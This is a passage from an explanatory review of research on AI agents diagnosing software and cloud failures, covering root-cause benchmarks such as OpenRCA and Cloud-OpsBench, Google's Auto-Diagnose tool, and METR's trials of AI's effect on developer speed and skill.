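*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside software, suggests why evidence alone may not be enough. Agents had to find faults in simulated gene networks by running experiments. Where experiments could separate the true cause from a rival, the agents ran at least one that did so in 91% of sessions, but they named the right cause in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one. In a follow-up, models got the complete record of an investigation and two possible causes. They chose correctly in 88% to 100% of cases when they were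 also told what results to expect from each cause, but in only 51% to 74% when they had to work this out themselves. Similarly, seeing a database's current locks would be of limited use to an agent that can't work out what the locks should look like if its hypothesis is true.

Agents also leave available evidence unread, as Pinto's agent did with the deployment settings. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) planted faults in data pipelines and gave agents tools to inspect the pipelines. Seven models found the right cause in 48% of cases on average, and they often ignored useful records such as query plans, which show how a database carries out a query.

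Pinto's evidence suggests that the agent's reasoning produced several of the wrong guesses, and that its lack of access made them slow to rule out. Better access would probably have shortened most of the five investigations, but a better model might also have shortened some.

### Proposed remedies

Pinto proposes several tools that would work within a company's existing security controls:

- a service through which the agent can run read-only queries on locks, running transactions and rows
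- a recorder that continuously saves locks and complete deadlock reports
- a copy of the system that replays production traffic, so that failures caused by heavy load can recur safely
- a written list of hypotheses, with the evidence that refuted each one

Pinto tested none of these, and no one seems to have studied any of them on production database incidents. Pinto suggests replaying the same incidents with and without the new tools while keeping the model fixed.

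Recorders for PostgreSQL already exist. One of them, dventimi's *pgfr_record*, regularly samples locks, active sessions and what they are waiting for. But infrequent samples can miss short events, according to Pigsty's *pgfr analyze*, and many locks are short. For the deadlock in Pinto's study, access to the database server's log would have been enough, without a new recorder.

Replaying production traffic is still mostly a proposal. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) lists it as a possible way to test hypotheses about a running service. It also recommends that agents note which hypothesis each data request tests and whether the data was complete. An agent could then tell a database with no blocking locks from one where nobody had recorded the locks.

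*TraceCoder* (2026) tests simple versions of two of these remedies on short Python programs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full system solved 89.0% of the tasks. That fell to 78.5% without traces of the running program and to 86.8% without the record of failed repairs. The traces therefore helped much more than the record, although short programs with ready-made tests are very different from a production database.

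### Do lists of refuted hypotheses help?

Pinto calls the written list the easiest remedy. The team already kept one in a folder that the agent could read in later sessions, and the five false starts happened anyway. Such a list can keep an agent from returning to an old idea, but not from proposing a new wrong one. Repetition wasn't the main problem in the slow-sending incident, where the agent proposed six different causes.

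Controlled tests on ordinary coding tasks have found small or uncertain benefits from giving a model records of earlier failures. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, had a small model retry 181 failed repairs of Python bugs. A plain retry succeeded 29.8% of the time. Adding a record of the earlier failure raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the record, but none of the gains was statistically significant. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), a short record of one failed attempt raised the success rate on scientific coding tasks from 31.6% to 36.8%, and a record drawn from three failed rounds raised it to 47.4%.

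*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found no benefit from reminding a small model of its last finding after older material had dropped out of its context window. The model solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without it. Running the same task twice without a reminder changed the outcome about one time in five, so chance can easily look like an effect in small studies of such reminders.

Notes help most when they contain something the agent can't find elsewhere. In an experiment in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a program had two interchangeable login modules, and only a note from an earlier session recorded which one the team had approved. A strong and a weak model both chose the wrong module in every trial without the note, and never chose it with the note. Results from production often can't be found elsewhere either. Nothing in the messaging system's code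 shows that changing the scheduler's interval had no effect on sending, so an agent in a new session can know this only if someone wrote it down.

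## Finding the cause of cloud failures from recorded telemetry

Pinto's agent often lacked the measurements it needed, but many cloud services already record far more than anyone can read. These records, called telemetry, include metrics (numbers measured over time, such as processor use), logs (messages that programs write as they run) and traces (records of a single request as it moves from service to service). Finding the cause of a failure therefore means interpreting existing data rather than adding probes.

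### How a fault spreads

TrainTicket is a demonstration train-booking application made of 41 services. In one of the test cases that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, describe, customers can't pay because a database has become read-only:

1. The database rejects every attempt to store new data.
2. The order service can't save its changes and writes an error to its log.
3. The payment service depends on the order service, so payments fail.

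The failure appears two services away from the fault. An engineer has to find out that payments depend on orders, read the order service's log, and continue from there to the database. Anyone who stops at that log will blame the order service, even though it works correctly, as the sorting function does in Zeller's program.

Faults can also spread between services that never call each other. If two services share a server and one of them uses up the processor, the other slows down, and no request trace connects them.

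### OpenRCA

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task that several later studies reuse. It contains 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market, with 68.5 GB of telemetry. The telemetry runs to 523 million lines, far too many for any context window, so an agent has to write programs to search it.

Each question gives a half-hour window in which something failed. A complete answer names the component where the failure began, the time it began and the reason, such as heavy disk reading. Most questions require only one or two of these. The model chooses components and reasons from lists in the prompt, and it gets a point only if every required item is correct.

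Xu and colleagues also built an agent, RCA-agent, in which one model directs the investigation and another writes and runs the code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 11.3% of the cases, the best result at the time, but none of the cases that required all three items. It solved 16.8% of the cases that required only one. Random guessing from the lists would find the right component about 5% of the time and the right reason about 11%.

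Scores have risen a lot since then. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. The highest scores are in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, GPT-5.5 scored 44.9% and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 46.1%. Both reached about 58% with OpsHarness, software that learns from earlier cases. These figures come from the most recent fifth of the cases, about 70, and give the three systems equal weight, so a single telecom case can change the average by three points. Huang and colleagues left out the most expensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

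Models still do poorly on newer tests. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), frontier models scored below 50% at diagnosing incidents in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run services across groups of machines. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* reports that the best models found the cause in only 25% of 1,079 incidents, and that models named an implausible cause in up to 40%. Traversal sells AI tools for this work, so it has an interest in showing that general models fall short. In OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to OpenRCA, Fang, Yang and colleagues label the path from the fault to the symptoms in 500 cases.

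### How agents misread telemetry

Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran RCA-agent on all 335 OpenRCA cases with each of five models, mostly from 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 12.5%. Claude Code then went through the 1,675 runs with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant component, and people verified its answers. The researchers sorted the errors into 12 types. These seven concern the investigation itself, and one run could contain several:

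| Error | Share of runs | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Read a meaning into the data that the values don't support | 71% | 67–80% |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 64% | 54–74% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 40% | 34–45% |
| Wrote faulty code | 27% | 2–66% |
| Relied on only one kind of telemetry | 27% | 12–39% |
| Looked at the wrong time window | 23% | 14–34% |
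| Didn't check a finding against other data | 19% | 12–35% |

Three of the other five types were kinds of miscommunication between the two halves of the agent, and the remaining two were running out of memory and running out of steps. The errors with time windows came mainly from mismatched time zones in the dataset, so they partly reflect a flaw in the benchmark.

Huang and colleagues describe a run in which the most common errors combined. An agent had to explain why the telecom system had slowed down around 02:15. It found the right time window and looked for the measurement that had changed most, which was a counter of network errors on a server called os_022. It therefore identified the network there as the cause, but that counter is always erratic when the system is busy. The real cause was an overloaded processor in docker_003, a container (an isolated environment in which a service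 runs). Processor use in that container had risen modestly from near zero.

The agent read the numbers correctly but compared them wrongly. Suppose the error counter usually varies by about 400 and rises by 600, while the container's processor use usually varies by 1 percentage point and rises by 20. The counter's rise is the larger number, but it is only one and a half times the usual variation, while the rise in processor use is 20 times the usual variation and much harder to explain as chance.

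People make this mistake too. At a large cloud provider that Huang and colleagues studied, an engineer saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The cause was a container whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer noted that session counts are unreliable evidence on their own. When a similar alert came six days later, the engineer checked the containers first and quickly found the faulty one.

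### Testing the reasoning alone

RCA-agent has to write code to search the raw data, so it can fail before it starts to reason about causes. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, removed this step. They used ordinary statistical programs to reduce the telemetry to a list of alerts, such as an alert that a metric had moved more than three standard deviations from its average. The model received the alerts and could consult a map of which services call each other and which share a server.

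Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 trials with six open-weight models on two systems, MicroSS and the online market from OpenRCA. Each model gave three possible causes for each case. The best model overall, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, included the right component and type of fault among its three in at most 36% of the MicroSS cases and 9% of the market cases. Guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%. Clean input was therefore not enough for these models, but they were much weaker than today's frontier models, so the result is little evidence of how those would do with the same alerts.

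Letting the model investigate step by step didn't help much. On MicroSS, Qwen 3 scored 36% when it got all the information at once, 35% when it looked things up as it went, and 30% when it first had to write a plan.

The researchers also withheld one kind of telemetry at a time. Without metrics, the models got worse at locating the fault, and without logs they got worse at naming its type. But without traces, they often did better. When they had traces, the models concentrated on the recorded calls and neglected other connections, such as shared servers. More evidence can therefore make a diagnosis worse if the model gives it too much weight.

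GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of reasoning error. Correct answers were at least 45% less likely in runs with any one of four errors: fixing on one explanation early, choosing evidence arbitrarily, repeating the same steps, or keeping a belief after later evidence had contradicted it. A difficult case can cause both the error and the wrong answer, so preventing these errors might not improve accuracy by as much.

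### Correct answers with missing evidence

Cloud-OpsBench scores an agent's investigation as well as its answer. Wang and colleagues introduced 754 faults of 57 types into two demonstration applications, TrainTicket and Online Boutique. They checked that each fault had taken effect, then saved the output of 12 standard diagnostic tools. An agent chooses which tools to use and receives the saved output, so all agents can draw on the same data for each incident.

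For each case, experts listed the facts needed to prove the cause and accepted different routes to finding them. An answer is correct if it names the right component and type of fault. The evidence is complete if the agent also retrieved all the facts on at least one of these routes.

Of the eleven models in the main comparison, GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on Online Boutique, at 78%, and GPT-5 on TrainTicket, at 68%. But GPT-5 often reached the right answer without proving it:

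| GPT-5's result | Online Boutique | TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with complete evidence | 35% | 39% |
| Correct, with incomplete evidence | 33% | 29% |
| Wrong, with complete evidence | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong, with incomplete evidence | 28% | 30% |

Almost half of its correct answers lacked some of the evidence. To find out whether the scoring was too strict, the researchers read 100 such runs from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without looking for its source. In another 22, it had guessed between explanations that its evidence couldn't distinguish. In the other five, it had proved the cause in a way that the experts hadn't listed.

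In one case, response times in the shop's product catalogue had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly answered that the code contained an artificial delay (a three-second pause), but it never opened the code. It had a list of possible fault types to choose from that included "artificial delay", and nobody gets such a list in a real incident.

Missing evidence can also make a correct diagnosis hard to act on. In another case, Kubernetes was set to send shipping requests to containers labelled `shipping_service`, but the containers' label was `shippingservice`. The agent correctly reported that the setting and the label didn't match, but it never looked up the label, so it couldn't identify the correct setting.

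Some models had the opposite problem. Qwen3-14B collected complete evidence and still gave the wrong answer in 22% of the Online Boutique cases.

The hardest faults on TrainTicket were slowdowns caused by busy processors or network trouble. They cause delays that spread through many services but leave no clear error message. GPT-5 diagnosed none of them correctly, and the best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, diagnosed 29%.

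### The model or the software around it?

Kim and colleagues attribute the most common errors to the agent program, because all five models used the same program and made these errors at similar rates. But the models could also have shared weaknesses, and later results suggest that they did. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 31.8% on OpenRCA with RCA-agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 11.3% with the same program. The sets of cases differ, but the better model seems to have raised the score a great deal without a new program.

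Kim and colleagues also tried to fix the agent by giving Claude Sonnet 4 two new prompts on 70 of the bank cases. One required it to form a hypothesis about every category of measurement, and the other described the common mistakes. With the first prompt, the agent examined more kinds of data but still misread them about as often. Neither prompt meaningfully improved its diagnoses.

Changing how the two halves of the agent communicate worked better. The directing model had received only a summary of what the other model's code did. When it also received the code and the full output, misunderstandings fell by about 15 percentage points for the model that benefited most, and runs took 22% less time. Correct diagnoses rose from one to three for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from none to two for GPT-5 mini, and from two to three for Solar Pro 2, each out of 41 cases. These gains are small enough that they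 could be due to chance. The 41 cases also seem to have been unusually hard, since Gemini had solved 20% of the bank cases overall.

OpsHarness provides a better test of what the surrounding software can add. It starts with general instructions for diagnosis and a description of the system. After each case, a person tells it the actual cause. It then compares successful and failed runs and proposes a new rule, for example that session counts vary with load and a diagnosis shouldn't rest on them alone. It keeps the rule only if the rule improves accuracy or reduces cost on the cases it came from and does no harm on a separate sample.

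Huang and colleagues let OpsHarness learn from the first 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. They used OpenRCA and RCAEval, a collection of faults in three demonstration applications:

| Model | General coding agent alone | With OpsHarness, before learning | With OpsHarness, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 53% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46% | 51% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 38% | 56% |
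| DeepSeek-V4 | 20% | 32% | 48% |

On average, the general instructions added 5 percentage points and the learned rules another 18. The agents most lacked knowledge of the particular system, such as which counters are always erratic. This resembles Naur's explanation of why a program's builders diagnose it best, except that OpsHarness writes the knowledge down and the agents can use it.

Huang and colleagues' table suggests that the model matters about as much as the software, although they conclude that reasoning isn't what holds general agents back. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek-V4 by 31 points without OpsHarness and by 18 points with it. The weaker models gained most from OpsHarness, but even after learning, DeepSeek-V4 scored below GPT-5.5 alone.

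In a separate experiment, OpsHarness diagnosed a series of cases, and learning along the way improved its accuracy only with the check on new rules. By the end, it was right 83% of the time with the check and 33% without it, compared with 43% when it learned nothing. One unchecked rule was to pay more attention to network problems. This helped the agent diagnose the network faults that had prompted the rule, but it then began to blame the network for processor and memory faults.

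Showing a model examples of successful diagnoses doesn't always help. In Cloud-OpsBench, three models got examples from failures with similar symptoms. Their average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on Online Boutique but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an example may lead the model to the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues also ran GLM-5.1 in five agent programs. On TrainTicket, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%, while the share of cases with complete evidence ranged from 36% to 81%. Codex did best on both measures. The choice of program therefore had more effect on how thoroughly the model investigated than on how often it was right.

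### Doubts about the tests

Xu and colleagues describe OpenRCA's failures as coming from real systems. But 148 of its 335 cases come from an online market that Riddell and colleagues identify as Online Boutique, the demonstration shop that Cloud-OpsBench also uses. They list the market's faults as injected, meaning that someone caused them deliberately.

Injecting faults gives researchers reliable labels, since they know which fault they caused, but it makes the task simpler than a real diagnosis. The expected answer in OpenRCA may be "high processor load in this container", and if that fault was injected, nothing further needs explaining. In a real incident, an engineer would ask why the load was high and might find a faulty update or a sudden rise in traffic. A full diagnosis would give the chain of events that explains all the observations, and many of these labels name only an event partway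 along that chain.

Some labels may also be impossible to infer, so a perfect score may be out of reach. Three engineers checked 412 candidate failures for OpenRCA and removed 77 because data was missing, the telemetry didn't reveal a cause, or the evidence contradicted the label. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* argues that gaps in the evidence remain. Huang and colleagues sampled the OpsHarness failures with the most tangled telemetry and found that human operators had also failed to diagnose more than 75% of them.

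OpenRCA can also mark an answer correct when its explanation is wrong. In an example from the original paper, the task was only to identify which component of the bank's system had failed. RCA-agent named the server Tomcat01 and concluded that it was losing network packets and might be leaking memory. The labeled cause was network delay. The answer counted as correct because the component was right, but an engineer who trusted the explanation could have spent hours looking for a memory leak.

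Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) examined three collections of such tests in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* and warn that overall scores can be a poor guide to what will work on a particular system. In Huang and colleagues' results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, RCA-agent beat Claude Code by 54% to 24% on the bank's failures but lost by 9% to 36% on the telecom failures.

The same kinds of injected fault recur throughout a benchmark, so a learning agent such as OpsHarness may have learned what the researchers tend to inject as well as how the system behaves. Testing it only on later cases doesn't prevent this. Its results at the cloud provider are better evidence, because the 88 anomalies there came from real changes to the system and engineers had confirmed them. Across two agent programs and three models, average accuracy rose from 24% to 74%. Real incidents recur too, so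 a company can benefit from an agent that remembers them, but an agent that has learned mostly from repeated faults may still do badly on a new one. Huang and colleagues found that most of OpsHarness's remaining errors were on kinds of fault it hadn't seen before.

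## Whether AI tools save debugging time

Whether a tool saves debugging time depends on how often it names the right cause and how long engineers spend checking its answers and recovering from wrong ones. Suppose finding a cause by hand takes 60 minutes, checking the tool's answer takes 10, and a wrong answer wastes another 40 before the engineer starts again by hand. A right answer then takes 10 minutes in total and a wrong one takes 110. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the average is 20 minutes. If it is right 30% of the time, about as often as AutoCrashFL ranked a correct file first, the average is 80 minutes, which is 20 minutes longer than working by hand.

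Studies of AI debugging tools can measure four different things: the tool's accuracy, the time developers take to fix a bug, how fast they feel they are working, and what they learn from the work. Developers can misjudge their own speed, and what they learn affects how well they handle the next bug. Most studies measure only one or two of the four.

### Google's diagnoses of failed tests

*LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Diagnose, a tool that Google has used on a very large scale to look for the causes of failed integration tests. These tests start several programs and check that they work together. In a survey of 6,059 Google developers, diagnosing such failures was among the five most frequent complaints. In a smaller survey, developers said diagnosis often took more than an hour and sometimes more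 than a day.

Much of the work is finding the right log. The test's main log often shows only a general error, such as a timeout, and the developer then has to open the other programs' logs one by one. Many of these logs contain warnings unrelated to the failure. The median failing test had 16 log files with 2,801 lines in total.

Auto-Diagnose runs automatically when a test fails. It merges the logs chronologically and sends them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model, along with some information about the programs involved. The prompt includes an instruction not to draw a conclusion about a program whose log is missing. The tool then posts the model's conclusion and the most relevant log lines on the page where developers review the code change.

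Three experts from Google's testing infrastructure team assessed the tool's diagnoses of 71 randomly chosen failures and judged 64 of them (90%) correct. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 81% to 95%. The standard was also lenient, since a diagnosis counted as correct if its conclusion or any of the log lines it listed gave accurate context for the root cause. For example, a diagnosis could count as correct if it listed a line showing which program failed to start, even if the reason for the failure was left unexplained.

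In the other seven cases, the test system had not properly saved the necessary logs after a crash, so missing evidence was the limiting factor. This is a much clearer result than in Pinto's database incidents.

Google turned the tool on across the company in May 2025. It has since run 224,782 times on 52,635 different tests, and half of its diagnoses appeared within 56 seconds. Developers could respond by clicking one of three buttons:

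| Button | Who clicks it | Clicks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please fix" | Reviewers of the code change | 436 | 84% |
| "Helpful" | Authors of the code change | 51 | 10% |
| "Not helpful" | Authors of the code change | 30 | 6% |

Ziftci and colleagues emphasise that only 6% of the responses were "Not helpful", but most of the rest were reviewers asking code authors to act on a diagnosis, which doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. Of the clicks from code authors, who had to fix the problem, 63% were "Helpful". The researchers suggest that dissatisfied people may be more likely to click. Only about one run in 435 got any response, so these figures are weak evidence of how users feel.

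None of this measures time saved. The researchers compare the 56 seconds with the time developers say they spend on diagnosis, but a developer still has to read the message, check it and repair the code. One developer said in an interview that the day's debugging had taken 10 to 15 minutes, but nobody knows how long it would have taken without the tool. To measure the time saved, Google could hide the diagnosis for a random half of the failures and compare how long the tests in each half take to pass again, and there are enough failures that even a small difference would show up.

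### Feeling faster while working slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Unlike Google's study, the trial had a control condition. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and the developers had contributed to them for five years.

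The developers listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

| | Time with AI, compared with time without it |
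|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers took an estimated 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. They reported their own working times, but screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown.

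Wrong suggestions seem to have contributed to the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew how to do, while one developer estimated that AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar task.

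Some developers also complained that the AI lacked undocumented knowledge, such as which unusual old data the code still had to handle. This is the kind of knowledge Naur described. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to show how much each of these factors contributed.

The main results don't separate bug fixes from other work, so they can't show whether AI slowed debugging in particular. One of the bugs was in a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned each extra exclamation mark as a separate sentence. Such a bug is easy to reproduce and probably easy to locate.

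Harder bugs were less likely to enter the trial. The researchers asked developers to choose tasks of at most two hours or split up longer ones, and the developers dropped 11 tasks that proved too hard. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant also describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

### When developers won't work without AI

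This kind of selection became a much bigger problem in METR's next trial, which began in August 2025. By then, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but called them an unreliable measure of AI's current effect.

| Group | Measured change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
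| 10 developers from the 2025 trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include no change. The true saving is probably larger than these figures suggest, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

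Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI. Using AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20. But if the developer submits only the first eight tasks to a trial, the trial will show no saving.

Other problems arose after METR randomly chose which tasks could be done with AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

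These are still METR's newest estimates of working with AI compared with working without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoided the problem of reluctant participants by letting everyone use AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This suggests that results from older models go out of date quickly. But the speed-up is a rough figure from one task, and it doesn't show how either model compares with no AI or how much either helps with debugging.

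People's own estimates are much higher than the measured effects. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that people had overestimated the benefit before. Some people may work three times as fast, since the later trial probably missed many of the largest gains, but neither a survey nor Torvalds's remark that an AI "enormously helped" him can establish this.

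### Trials of debugging itself

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) tested debugging separately from other programming. They gave 25 volunteers up to two hours to repair nine small programs, each with one bug. They randomly assigned the volunteers to work with the model GPT-4o mini (ten people) or without AI (15 people).

The programs were written in Eiffel, a language that lets programmers state exactly what each function must guarantee. A separate tool then tried to prove mathematically that the repaired code met these guarantees, which is a much stricter check than running a few tests.

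The group without AI solved more of the programs and submitted fewer wrong repairs. AI seemed to save some time on the easier programs, but nobody who used it solved the hardest one, a faulty search through a sorted list. Some participants repeatedly tried the model's suggestion, failed the proof, and tried to repair the suggestion without understanding what was wrong. Novices did better with AI, but experienced programmers did worse.

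Huang and colleagues considered the groups too small for detailed statistical analysis. GPT-4o mini was also a small model that could only answer questions and had probably seen little Eiffel code. An agent that can run the proof tool itself might do much better. The study is therefore better evidence of how wrong advice wastes time than of how often today's models give it.

*Time Travel* (2025), which tests a tool that adds a language model to bisection, reports a large saving in time, but on weaker evidence. Seven developers who didn't know the code each debugged one bug by hand and a different one with the tool. On average, they reported that the tool reduced debugging time by 45.6%. Self-reported estimates like this were wrong in METR's 2025 trial. With so few developers, differences in skill could also account for much of the reported reduction.

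Other tools help people judge patches instead of finding the bug for them. In *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), participants had 20 minutes per bug to choose a correct patch from several candidates. One of the tools, iFix, let them compare how the program behaved with different patches. The paper reports a one-third saving in debugging time, with seven people for each combination of bug and tool. A choice counted only if the patch was equivalent to the correct one, so participants couldn't succeed by quickly picking a patch that only hid the symptom. Users of the kernel agents also have to tell correct patches from ones that only hide the symptom.

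### What people learn

Using AI on one bug may also affect how well someone can debug the next one. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, with 52 mostly junior programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

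The group with AI finished in about 23 minutes on average and the group without it in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. That is plausible, but they hadn't planned to compare types of question, so the result needs confirming.

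Scores also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
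| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who relied on AI for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest. But participants chose their own way of working, and those who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask AI for help with debugging. The groups were also very small.

The quiz came right after the task, so it is weak evidence about skills months later. Results from other learning trials are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which having access to an assistant improved participants' scores when they later worked without it, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, people did worse once the assistance was gone,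 especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

If the same is true of debugging, engineers may learn more about a system by asking an agent to explain the chain of events than by asking only for a patch. That would matter most in large systems, where people such as Wilcox and Yan relied on knowledge from earlier work.

### Hard bugs remain unmeasured

None of these studies measures how much time AI saves in finding the root cause of a hard bug in a large system. Their tasks were much shorter than the weeks such a bug can take. Studies with more participants have the same limitation. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), for instance, had 103 people repair short pieces of code to test whether error messages rewritten by a language model help.

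| Study | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Work on large projects the developers knew | 2 hours per task on average |
| Huang and colleagues | Repair nine small programs | Up to 2 hours in total |
| Shen and Tamkin | Write two short programs with a new library | Up to 35 minutes in total |
| *Show Me Why It's Correct* | Choose a correct patch | Up to 20 minutes per bug |
| *Beyond the Traceback* | Repair short pieces of code | About 24 minutes for the whole session |

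A trial of hard bugs would be difficult partly because such bugs are rare and vary widely in how long they take to diagnose. Suppose the typical hard bug takes eight hours, and about two thirds take between 3 and 22 hours. A trial would need about 315 bugs diagnosed with AI and 315 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving in time. This assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and it uses the usual 5% significance threshold. The work would take roughly 7,500 hours, or about four years for one engineer, and would cost about $1.1 million at the $150 an hour that METR first paid. If AI halved the time, about 33 bugs in each group would be enough.

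Researchers can reduce these numbers if they know in advance how hard each task is. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, which helped the researchers adjust for difficulty. Forecasts for hard bugs are likely to be much worse, because people often can't tell how hard a bug is until they know its cause.

An engineer who has found a bug's cause without AI can't forget it and try again with AI. Researchers could give the same bug to two engineers, one with AI and one without, but one may know that part of the system much better, and only a few people may know it well at all. Researchers would also have to decide what to do with bugs that go unsolved. Leaving those out would hide the cases where AI made a diagnosis possible.

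Keeping the control group from using AI is hard too. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the control group used it anyway. A company would also be reluctant to withhold a useful tool for an experiment during a real outage, especially when every wrong guess may mean another deployment.

A more practical approach would be to repeat the study by Böhme and colleagues, in which twelve people debugged the same 27 bugs, but give half the participants an agent. Researchers could then compare the two groups' times, diagnoses and patches. But the programs in that study had fewer than 20,000 lines, and the fixes may be in models' training data. A company with a large private system, such as SAP, could instead assign crashes it has already solved to engineers who didn't work on them. Those fixes would probably not be in a model's training data, but the engineers might know the relevant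 code less well than its usual maintainers.
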